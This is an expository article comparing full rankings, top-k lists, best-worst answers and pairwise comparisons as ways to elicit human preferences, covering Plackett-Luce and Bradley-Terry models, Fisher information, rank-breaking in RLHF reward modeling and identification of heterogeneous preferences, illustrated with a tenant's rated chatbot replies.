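# Full rankings versus top choices as ways of learning human values

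## The answer formats and the model used to read them

Preference elicitation means learning what people value by asking them to judge options, such as candidates, policy goals, products or replies from an AI system. Whoever designs a survey, a ballot or a set of training data has to decide how much of an ordering to ask for. A full ranking orders all the options from best to worst. A top-k list orders only the best k, and a best choice is a top-k list with k = 1. Statisticians, economists and voting theorists have studied these formats for decades. The formats also matter to AI developers, who train chatbots on people's judgements of chatbot answers.

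Suppose Maria asks a chatbot how to tell her landlord that the rent will be late, and she sees four responses. Response A is polite but vague, B is a short letter she could send as is, C advises her to invent an illness, and D is a good letter but two pages long. Maria likes B best, then D, then A, then C. The question the developer asks her about the responses determines how much of this ranking the developer learns.

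If a person ranks four options B, D, A, C from best to worst, a best choice records only B. A top-2 list records B and then D, and a full ranking records all four in order. A best–worst answer records B as best and C as worst. A pairwise comparison is a best choice between two options, so what it records depends on which two the developer shows. If the developer shows A and C, the person picks A, and the answer doesn't record that they like B more.

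| Format | Maria's answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Pairs settled, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Top-2 list | B, D | 12 | 3.58 | 5 |
| Best–worst answer | B best, C worst | 12 | 3.58 | 5 |
| Full ranking | B, D, A, C | 24 | 4.58 | 6 |

Any of four options can take first place and any of the remaining three can take second, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 top-2 lists. Either of the last two can take third, which makes 12 × 2 = 24 full rankings. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely, and a choice among N equally likely answers carries log₂ N bits. With four options, a full ranking therefore adds exactly one bit to a top-2 list, which gives the order of the two responses Maria likes least. The gap between a best choice and a full ranking grows quickly with the number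 of options. With nine, a best choice carries at most 3.17 bits and a full ranking at most 18.47.

### Why the bit counts are only ceilings

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves the bound in a similar setting, where someone picks one of N finished training runs. The pick conveys at most log₂ N bits about the standard behind it. Both steps of the proof also apply to Maria. First, her answer can't convey more information about her values than its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is beforehand. Second, that entropy can't exceed log₂ N. The entropy is below log₂ N when some answers are unlikely from the start (few people would put C first). If part of the answer is noise, it conveys less about her values than its entropy allows.

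People's comparisons are quite noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

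A rough calculation converts this into bits. If each answer matches the person's settled preference with probability p, independently on the two days, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. An answer that is wrong one time in five carries at most about 0.28 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for an error-free answer. The sample is small, and a single error rate for all pairs is too simple given the difference between "much" and "slightly", but the estimate suggests that a ranking, too, carries well under the 4.58 bits sometimes quoted for it.

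AI models also serve as annotators, meaning they judge responses to produce training data, and their verdicts are inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports repeated runs of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on the same 29 comparison tasks. On average, about one verdict in seven flipped, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Each model gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the tasks and flipped about half the time on its worst task.

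An answer can be unpredictable without being informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a coin toss between two responses has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about their value. An even split among annotators may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse but has a flaw nobody had time to notice, such as an error buried in fluent text.

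### Random utility and the Plackett–Luce model

To infer values from noisy answers, a statistician has to assume where the noise enters. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value for the person. Each time the person answers, the model adds a random amount to every value, and the person reports the order of the totals. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) lists several versions that differ in the shape of the noise. Normal noise gives the probit model. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side, gives the Plackett–Luce model, which is by far the most convenient for rankings.

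The model is convenient because it can also be described as repeated choice. The person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on until every option is ranked. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) traces this construction to Luce (1959) and to Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), which applied his distribution over orderings to election votes. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) restates Yellott's 1977 lemma that the two descriptions agree, since sorting options by their values plus independent Gumbel noise gives exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

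Write v(B) for the value of option B, and w(B) for its weight, the exponential of that value: w(B) = e^v(B). The probability that Maria names B as her best choice is B's share of the total weight:

P(B) = w(B) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)]

The probability of a full ranking is a product of such shares, with the chosen option leaving the denominator each time:

P(B, D, A, C) = w(B) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)] × w(D) / [w(A) + w(C) + w(D)] × w(A) / [w(A) + w(C)]

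The last place needs no factor, since only one option remains. *PLMIX* (2016) compares the process to drawing from an urn. If Maria's responses have weights of 4 for B, 3 for D, 2 for A and 1 for C, the urn holds ten balls marked with those letters in those numbers. She draws a B with probability 4/10. After all the B balls are removed, three of the remaining six are marked D, so the next factor is 3/6. After the D balls are removed, two of the last three are marked A, which gives 2/3. B, D, A, C is the most likely of the 24 rankings, but its probability is only the product of these factors, 2/15, or about 13%.

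The same numbers also give the probabilities of shorter answers. For a top-2 list, the product stops after two factors, so B and then D has probability 4/10 × 3/6, or 20%. For other partial answers, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) adds up the probabilities of every full ranking that fits the answer. Two rankings put B first and C last, with probabilities of 13.3% and 10%, so this best–worst answer has a probability of 23.3%.

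With only two options on the screen, a single factor is left, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(B over D) = w(B) / [w(B) + w(D)] = 1 / [1 + e^−(v(B) − v(D))]

The probability of choosing B over D is 4/7, or 57%, and the probability of choosing B over C is 4/5, or 80%. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding the same amount to every value changes nothing, so neither pairwise comparisons nor full rankings can show whether Maria found all four responses useful or all four useless.

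The model rests on a strong assumption, Luce's choice axiom. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), this means that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the set they come from. The odds of choosing B over D are 4 to 3 whether or not A and C are on the screen. The axiom is doubtful when options resemble each other. If the chatbot added a near copy of B, the copy would probably take most of its support from B and little from D, which would shift the odds between B and D. The axiom also lets us treat a ranking of d items as d − 1 independent choices, all equally reliable. Maria's odds of choosing A over C are 2 to 1 at the bottom of a ranking, the same as if someone had asked her about that pair alone when she was fresh. Experiments would be needed to tell whether people take the same care over their lower ranks.

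Real votes depart from the model, but only slightly. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous AI responses. Giving each language model a single score rules out cycles, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first by more than any set of scores allows. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can produce cycles even if each voter is consistent.

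A more troubling objection is that the noise term in a random utility model absorbs different kinds of inconsistency, which the model cannot tell apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that if an annotator chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, the model may fairly read this as a weak preference. But the model will also fit answers from someone who has no view, or who is swayed by the wording or the order of presentation. Collecting more answers does not average out noise that leans one way. In their analysis, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

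### From answers to a chatbot's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect annotators' judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the predicted value of a response to a given prompt. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Annotators never see most of the responses that the reward model scores, so it has to extrapolate wherever their judgements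 leave gaps, and those extrapolations affect how the language model behaves.

The reward model usually learns its scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual choice. If Maria prefers B to C, and the reward model scores B at 1 and C at 0, the formula gives her choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

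Developers often collect more information than they feed into this formula. For InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. The company then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. Developers can instead fit the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole ranking. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that under that model both methods recover the true values, but fitting the whole ranking is more precise. Tang and Feng observe that many academic studies discard still more, scoring several responses and keeping only the highest and the lowest. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model,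 but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says it mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to put into rules. These have no answer key, and the format of the annotators' answers matters most for them.

### Information, noise, manipulability and the bottom of the list

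A format is worth the effort if its answers are informative, if noise does not obscure them, and if people have little to gain by answering falsely. A format can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls rankings of several responses more informative than pairwise comparisons and about as easy to collect. Rankings do carry more information in theory, as the bit counts show. Whether they are as easy to collect is an empirical question, and if Maria is tired by the time she compares A and C, her ordering of those two may add very little information.

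People may have a reason to misreport their preferences when their answers have consequences they care about. Suppose Maria wants the chatbot to write short letters and knows that the developer will pool her answers with other people's. D, the two-page letter, is the serious rival to B, so she has a reason to rank D last, even below the advice to lie, which she likes less. She cannot do this if she is asked only for her best choice, but if B has no chance of winning, she may name D to keep something worse from winning. The statistical methods used in RLHF do not remove the motive to misreport. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a Bradley–Terry score fitted to many people's comparisons can act as a hidden rule for weighing their interests against each other, and can give them reasons to misreport.

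A best choice also doesn't show how a person orders the options she dislikes. Maria picked neither A nor C, so her answer doesn't distinguish between them. But A is merely unhelpful, while C tells her to deceive someone, and a developer who cares about honesty would want to know that she ranks C below A. With four options, a best–worst answer captures this with one extra pick, but with nine it leaves the seven in the middle unordered.

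Even a complete ranking is harder to interpret at the bottom than at the top. *Independence of alternatives in ranking models* (2020) recounts Debreu's 1960 objection that Luce's axiom leads to inconsistencies when people rank from worst to best. With Maria's weights, the Plackett–Luce model gives C a 55% chance of coming last if she ranks from the top, but the chance is 48% if she starts from the bottom and repeatedly picks the worst remaining response, with probability proportional to one over its weight. Both versions give identical odds for every pair of responses, so pairwise comparisons can't show which one describes her. The values a statistician infers from her dislikes will therefore depend on a guess about which end she started from.

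## Statistical theory: how much each answer tells when values are shared

A bit count shows how many different answers a format allows, but a developer usually wants to know how many answers it takes to estimate the values of the responses to a given precision. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is easy to compute under the Plackett–Luce model if everyone has the same values. Suppose a hundred people see Maria's four responses and value them as she does, so that their answers differ only through noise. Their answers are then independent samples from the same distribution.

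### Fisher information for four options

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of an answer changes when a value changes. It is calculated from the slopes of the logarithm of that probability with respect to each option's value. These slopes are squared, summed over the options, and averaged over all possible answers. When the slopes are steep, a small error in the values makes the observed answers noticeably less likely, so the error can be detected from the data.

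Take one choice among r equally good options. The slope is 1 − 1/r for the option that the person picks and −1/r for each of the others. The squares add up to

(1 − 1/r)² + (r − 1) × (1/r)² = 1 − 1/r

A choice between two options therefore gives 0.5 units of information, and a choice among four gives 0.75. A full ranking of K options is a chain of choices, first among K options, then among K − 1, and so on down to two. The information from successive choices adds up, so the ranking gives

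(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, arrive at the same quantity when they prove a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate values from rankings.

| Format, with four equally good options | Fisher information | Answers that match 100 full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.50 | 383 |
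| Best choice | 0.75 | 256 |
| Top-2 list | 1.42 | 135 |
| Best–worst answer | 1.79 | 107 |
| Full ranking | 1.92 | 100 |

The Cramér–Rao bound converts these units into the smallest standard error that an unbiased method can achieve. Fitting the Plackett–Luce formula comes close to this bound when there are many answers. The standard error for the estimated gap between two equally good responses is about 0.28 with 100 best choices and about 0.18 with 100 full rankings. The odds of 4 to 3 between B and D correspond to a gap of 0.29, which a statistician with only 100 best choices could easily miss.

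A best–worst answer gives a quarter more information than a top-2 list, even though both have the same number of possible versions and settle the same number of pairs. This is because last place has the steepest slope, so it gives the most information about an option's value. The slopes for a full ranking of four are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, from first place to last. Naming only the worst option would give 1.56 units, about twice as much as naming only the best.

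That advantage depends on people ranking from the top. If they rank from the bottom, the figures swap, and naming the best option gives 1.56 units while naming the worst gives 0.75. In both cases, a best–worst answer gives 1.79 units and a full ranking gives 1.92, which favours these two formats when nobody knows where people start.

Full rankings still give the most information, and best choices the least, when the options are not equally good. With Maria's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a best choice gives 0.70 units, a top-2 list 1.30 and a full ranking 1.71. Unequal weights also change how the information is spread over the options. Moving from best choices to full rankings raises the information about B, the favourite, from 0.24 to 0.44 units, and about C, the response that advises a lie, from 0.09 to 0.36. People rarely name C as the best, so best choices give little information about how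 bad it is.

Khetan and Oh found the same pattern in simulated data. They generated 16,000 answers about sets of 128 options, drawn from a pool of 1,024. Each answer showed which options held 16 of the 128 places, and which options lay between those places, but not the order within each group. When the 16 places were the top ones, the estimates were much worse for weak options than for strong ones. When the places were scattered at random through the list, the errors were about the same for every option, and the overall error was smaller.

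### What happens with longer lists

Choosing the best of K options gives 1 − 1/K units of information, which stays below 1 however large K is. The information from a full ranking has no upper limit as K grows.

| Options shown | Best choice | Top-2 list | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.76 | 6.17 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 16.40 |

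Each extra option also adds a value to estimate. A best choice among 20 options gives less than one unit of information, spread over 20 values. The number of best choices needed for a given precision therefore grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of options, while the number of full rankings needed hardly changes.

The table describes questions that everyone answers about the same options. A developer with a large pool can do better by choosing what to show next based on earlier answers, for example by dropping responses that keep losing. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) ask whether showing larger sets helps in that case. The developer has n options, shows k of them at a time, and must find a near-best option with probability at least 1 − δ. An option is near-best if it would beat the true best with probability above 1/2 − ε.

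With best choices, the number of answers needed in the worst case grows as

(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The set size k does not appear in the formula, so the developer needs the same number of answers whether people see two responses at a time or fifty. A larger set tests more options at once, but each option wins less often, and the two effects cancel. With 100 responses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 30,000 answers, multiplied by a constant that the theory leaves open. If people give top-m lists, the requirement falls by a factor of m, so top-5 lists would reduce 30,000 to 6,000. Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that reach these limits up to logarithmic factors.

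Recovering the whole order takes more answers. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), by the same two researchers, allows an algorithm to swap two options only if their weights differ by less than ε, where the best option has weight 1. Learning from best choices then takes on the order of (n/ε²) × ln(n/δ) answers, again whatever the set size. Top-m lists again divide this number by m, and no algorithm that treats all the options alike can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

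These results rest on strong assumptions. Every answer must come from the same Plackett–Luce model with fixed weights, independently of earlier answers, and the fifth place in a list must fit the model as well as the first. The bounds also describe the hardest cases, in which many options are nearly as good as the best.

Large sets can reduce the number of answers needed in easier cases. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) derive a requirement that depends on the actual weights and includes the factor Θ/k, where Θ is the sum of the k largest weights. If the best option has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.99, this factor is about 0.99 for sets of ten, so large sets barely reduce the number of answers needed. If the others have weight 0.01, the factor is about 0.11, because one option wins nearly every time and each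 answer is evidence that it beats nine rivals. Asking for the best choice from a large set is therefore an efficient way to find a clear favourite, but an inefficient way to tell good options apart.

Saha and Gopalan count answers, although ranking nine options takes longer than comparing two. Hajek and colleagues instead count the options shown to people. In their setting, m people each rank k options, drawn at random from a pool of n. To estimate all the values reliably, the total number of options shown, m × k, must be at least of order n, and order n × log n is enough. This holds for short rankings, long rankings and pairwise comparisons, so for the same number of options shown, the format changes the error only by a constant factor.

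Full rankings still reduce the error by a useful constant factor. Hajek and colleagues simulated full rankings of 1,024 options and cut each one into smaller rankings, down to 512 separate pairs, keeping the number of options shown the same. Going from full rankings to pairs multiplied the squared error by about four when all options were equally good, and by about six when their values were spread out. No person could rank 1,024 options, but the formula K − H_K suggests that short rankings capture much of the gain. For the same number of options shown, rankings of four have about half the squared error of pairs, and rankings of nine a little over a third. Best choices, by contrast, give less information per option shown as the set grows, falling from 0.25 units for a pairwise comparison to 0.10 for a best choice among nine.

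If the pool falls into two groups and no one ever sees options from both, the data cannot show whether one group is better than the other, whatever the answer format. Hajek and colleagues' error bounds therefore depend on how well the sets overlap. The researchers recommend choosing the sets at random. Errors can also arise when an option is rarely compared, because it can get a high estimate by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options and pairwise comparisons in which the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best option, however large the dataset. They propose marking down options whose estimates are uncertain.

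### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank-breaking turns Maria's ranking B, D, A, C into six pairs. Six independent comparisons would give 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 units of information, but the ranking gives only 1.92 because some of the pairs follow from others. For example, if we know that she put B above D and D above A, we already know that she put B above A.

Software that treats the pairs as independent will therefore overstate the precision of its estimates. With four equally good options, the true standard errors are 29% larger than reported. With nine options, the 36 pairs appear to give 18 units but the ranking gives only 6.17, and the true standard errors are 83% larger than reported.

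Each pair in a complete Plackett–Luce ranking, taken alone, has exactly the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives it. Estimates that use all the pairs are therefore still consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the data grow, but they are less certain than the software reports.

Estimates can be inconsistent when a developer keeps only some of the pairs from a ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which selections of pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett–Luce model, and Khetan and Oh restate their condition. For each place in the ranking, the developer must either compare the option there with every option below it, giving all those comparisons the same weight, or leave out all of those comparisons.

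We can test three common practices against this condition. In Maria's urn, the true odds of B over C are 4 to 1. The last column shows the odds a developer would find by counting B–C pairs in a very large number of rankings.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Meets the condition? | Odds of B over C in the data |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Yes | 4.0 to 1 |
| Adjacent places only | No | 2.3 to 1 |
| Best against worst only | No | 11.3 to 1 |

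Using only adjacent pairs understates the gap between B and C. Because B is much better than C, the two tend to be adjacent when noise has pushed B down or C up, and in those rankings C has a good chance of coming out ahead. Using only the best and worst of each ranking overstates the gap, because C counts as ahead of B only when C comes first and B last, which takes two unlikely events in the same ranking. More data would not correct either estimate.

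Tang and Feng found that many academic studies take the shortcut of keeping only the best and the worst. This still puts B ahead of C, so a developer who cares only about the order may not mind. But RLHF also uses the size of the gap, because the learning algorithm weighs a higher score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the gap is exaggerated, the algorithm will accept more drift.

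The condition doesn't determine how much weight each place should get. Khetan and Oh divide each place's weight by the number of options below it. In a ranking of four, the three pairs that involve first place get a weight of 1/3 each, the two pairs between second place and the places below it get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1. Without these weights, first place counts three times as much as third, although a choice among four is only one and a half times as informative as a choice between two. The next table shows how much information each method extracts when the options are equally good.

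| Use of a full ranking | Four options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 1.80 | 5.40 |
| All pairs, weighted by place | 1.86 | 5.97 |
| Whole ranking fitted at once | 1.92 | 6.17 |

Splitting a ranking of four options into equally weighted pairs loses only about 6% of its information. The loss is about 12% with nine options and approaches 25% as the list grows. Weighting the pairs by place in the ranking recovers most of the lost information. In Khetan and Oh's simulations of top-k lists, weighted pairs were as accurate as fitting the whole lists, and more accurate than equally weighted pairs.

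Zhu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods for RLHF agrees with these figures. They proved that, for large samples, fitting the whole ranking is more precise than fitting its pairs. The proof assumes that a response's value is a weighted sum of known features, as it would be if developers trained only the last layer of a reward model. In simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, fitting the whole ranking also gave smaller errors, and the advantage was larger with nine options than with four. Their guarantee for finite samples is weaker for the whole ranking than for the pairs, but they attribute this to a loose proof. OpenAI's use of all pairs for InstructGPT was thus a sound choice that gave up a little precision. Training experiments are needed to show whether the loss affects the finished chatbot.

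Incomplete answers can be harder to split into pairs. A top-k list causes no difficulty, because each listed option has a known relation to everything below it, but a best–worst answer leaves the middle options unordered. If Maria names B as best and C as worst, five of the six pairs are known, but the order of A and D is not. Under the condition, only B's three pairs are usable, and D over C and A over C must be discarded. The usable pairs are worth 0.75 units, the same as a best choice, so asking for the worst response adds nothing. If she says only that B and D are her two favourites, in no particular order, none of the four known pairs is usable.

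We can avoid this by skipping the splitting and fitting the summed probability of the two rankings that match Maria's answer, which keeps the full 1.79 units. But the number of matching rankings grows very quickly with the number of options. In *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, Khetan and Oh (2016) offer a compromise that compares whole groups, such as D and A together against C, and lets the analyst choose how large the groups may be. Larger groups take more computing but give more accurate estimates. The approach relies on the Plackett–Luce model. Khetan and Oh report a finding by Azari Soufiani and colleagues that no consistent rank-breaking exists for random utility models in general.

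### When some ranks are less reliable than others

All these calculations rely on Luce's axiom to treat every rank as equally reliable, so the last step in a ranking of four counts for 0.5 units, as much as a separate pairwise comparison. However, experimental evidence suggests that lower ranks are noisier. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to short lists for a related reason, citing advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

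Suppose that half of the people order their last two options by tossing a coin. If those options are equally good, the last step gives 0.125 units instead of 0.5, even for a statistician who knows how common the coin tosses are. A statistician who doesn't know this will also get the values wrong. Among people whose last two options are A and C, true odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A would look like 1.4 to 1, and collecting more rankings would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Dropping the last place and fitting top-2 lists would be safer in that situation.

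Extra detail can also make rankings less accurate when people compare options in pairs. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) studies graded comparisons, in which people say whether one option is much better or only slightly better than the other. A counting rule adds up the grades each option receives and orders the options by their totals. Xu and colleagues prove that, once there are enough comparisons, the rule makes fewer mistakes if it ignores the grades and counts only wins and losses.

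Ignoring the grades matters only when the signal in them is weak. The benefit is greatest when the grades' sizes vary a lot compared with their average, and it is larger when the options are far apart in value than when they are close.

The proof uses Xu and colleagues' model, in which the gap between two options affects which one wins but not how large the grade is. This assumption favours the simpler answers, because the grades then contain no information about the order and adding them up only adds noise. A method that fitted the model properly would ignore the grades and do equally well with either kind of data. Real grades probably contain some information, since the "much better" verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were more consistent on a second try than the "slightly better" ones.

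Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website, treating the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. Wins and losses predicted held-out preferences more accurately than summed differences did, although the test scored only which film a user preferred, not by how much. This result for graded pairwise comparisons does not carry over directly to rankings, because a grade adds detail to a comparison the person has already made, while each lower place in a ranking comes from a new comparison between options. The lower places contain some information about the order unless people fill them in at random.

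## Identification results: what each format can reveal when people differ

The calculations so far assumed that everyone has the same values, so more answers always brought the developer closer to those values. In real populations, though, some people want a chatbot's letters short and others want them long, and the developer may want to know how many people hold each view, and how strongly. Economists call this a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data would settle it. Suppose millions of people each give one anonymous answer. The developer then knows exactly how often each answer occurs, but never sees two answers from the same person. In some formats, very different populations would still produce identical data.

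### Opposite tastes look like indifference

Pairwise comparisons have this problem, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their model, each response has measurable features, and a person's value for it is a weighted sum of those features. The weights, written β, differ from person to person. Suppose brevity is the only feature, and one response is a unit briefer than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with weight β picks the briefer one with probability

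σ(β) = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

Now let half the population have weight β and the other half −β. Since σ(−β) = 1 − σ(β), the share of people who pick the briefer response is

½ σ(β) + ½ σ(−β) = ½ σ(β) + ½ [1 − σ(β)] = ½

With β = 2, the half who like brevity pick the briefer response 88% of the time and the other half pick it 12% of the time, so the average is 50%. It is also 50% with β = 5, when preferences are much stronger, and with β = 0, when nobody cares about length. Comparing responses that differ by more or less than one unit doesn't help tell these cases apart, because it only rescales β and the average stays at 50%.

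Uneven splits cause problems too. Suppose 60% of people have weight 2 and 40% have weight −2. The 40% cancel out an equal number of those with weight 2, so the data match those from a population in which 20% have weight 2 and 80% are indifferent. In both populations, 57.6% of people pick the briefer response when the difference is one unit, and the shares are also equal for every other difference.

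A developer who assumes there are exactly two types of people can do better. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let each type have its own Bradley–Terry value for every option. They prove that pairwise comparisons among five or more options then determine both sets of values and the share of people in each type, apart from exceptional cases that take up zero volume in the space of possible values. One exception is when the two types have exactly opposite values. If their values are only nearly opposite, the comparisons may still determine them, but some other mix would produce almost the same data, so telling the two mixes apart could take an enormous number of answers.

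Anonymous comparisons can't even show which response has the higher average value. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this for a wide class of choice models in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose 60% of people prefer Maria's short letter B to the long letter D by 2 units, and 40% prefer D by 2 units. B wins 57.6% of the comparisons and has the higher average value. But B would also win 57.6% if the 60% preferred it by 3.15 units and the 40% preferred D by 6, even though D would then have the higher average by about half a unit.

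If developers still fit a single set of scores, the result depends on which responses they showed people. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third response's share of the alternatives in the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses direct preference optimization favours, even with unlimited data. Voting theory addresses the separate question of whether average value is the right goal for a group decision.

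### What a third option adds

The two halves of a split population cancel because the Bradley–Terry curve is symmetric. With three options, the symmetry disappears. Suppose the developer shows one short response and two long ones, with the same difference in length as before. An indifferent person would pick the short one a third of the time. A person with weight 2 picks it with probability e² / (e² + 2), or 79%, which is 45 points above one-third. A person with weight −2 picks it 6% of the time, which is 27 points below one-third.

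| Population | Short response against one long | Short response against two long |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Half at 2, half at −2 | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| 60% at 2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| 20% at 2, 80% indifferent | 57.6% | 42.4% |

A single menu of three can't distinguish an evenly split population from one in which everyone mildly likes brevity, with a weight of 0.39, because the short response would get 42.5% of the choices in both. A second menu, with two short responses and one long one, would distinguish them. The long response would get 42.5% from the evenly split population and 25% from the one that mildly likes brevity.

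Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 that, with enough variety in the menus, one best choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights. Their result, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to RLHF, needs five conditions:

- The random-coefficients logit model is correct. Values are weighted sums of known features, and people choose with Plackett–Luce probabilities given their own weights.
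- Every menu has at least three options.
- The features of each option take every value in some small region around zero. The responses must therefore differ in small steps and in all combinations.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- The weights have finite moments (averages of their powers) that do not grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all meet this condition.

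A chatbot that adapts to its users would break the independence condition, for instance by showing short responses mostly to people who have liked them before. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) gives an example of how misleading such data can be. In it, 10% of the people shown one menu choose a particular option, and 90% of those shown another menu choose it. If everyone had faced both menus, the shares would have been 50% on one and between 45% and 50% on the other.

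The model also assumes that each person's choices satisfy Luce's axiom, which is doubtful here because the two long responses resemble each other. If people treated them as copies of one option, the short response would get 50% of choices in both the split and the indifferent populations, so the third option would not help distinguish them.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three types of simulated people, using 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. The outgoing type, 30% of the population, liked phrases that suggest openness, extraversion and calm. The withdrawn type, also 30%, had the opposite preferences. The dutiful type, the other 40%, liked phrases that suggest conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each simulated person gave one answer, choosing either the better of two phrases or the best of three. An algorithm then sorted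 the people into probable types and trained a language model for each. The table shows how accurately the best of these models predicted each type's preferences, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Type | Best of three | Pairwise | One model for everyone | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 0.584 | 0.515 | 0.532 | 0.760 |
| Withdrawn | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.512 | 0.773 |
| Dutiful | 0.634 | 0.651 | 0.666 | 0.710 |

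The third option helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but made the result slightly worse for the dutiful type, for whom a single model trained on everyone's answers did better still. Best-of-three data did better for all three types on another measure, the average gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected phrases. Part of the gain may come from extra information, since a choice among three equally good options gives a third more Fisher information than a pairwise comparison. Identification guarantees an answer only in the limit of unlimited data, and even with the third option, accuracy for the opposite types stayed far below the figure of about 0.76 that Chidambaram and colleagues reached with plenty of data and known types.

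### Best choices from every menu can still hide the mix

Without a model of how values depend on features, even knowing people's top choices from every possible menu can leave the mix unknown. Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Here it is applied to four new responses to Maria's question: a short letter (*a*), a long letter (*b*), one that advises a lie (*c*) and a rude letter (*d*). Two towns, Norton and Sutton, rank them as follows.

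| | Half of the residents | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Norton | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Sutton | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In Norton, the people who like the short letter best think rudeness is worse than lying, while their counterparts in Sutton think lying is worse. A developer building a separate chatbot for people who like short letters would need to know which fault bothers them more, but the two towns give the same best choices on all eleven menus.

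| Menu | Best choices in both towns |
|---|---|
| Any menu with both a and b | Half a, half b |
| Any menu with a but not b | All a |
| Any menu with b but not a | All b |
| c and d only | Half c, half d |

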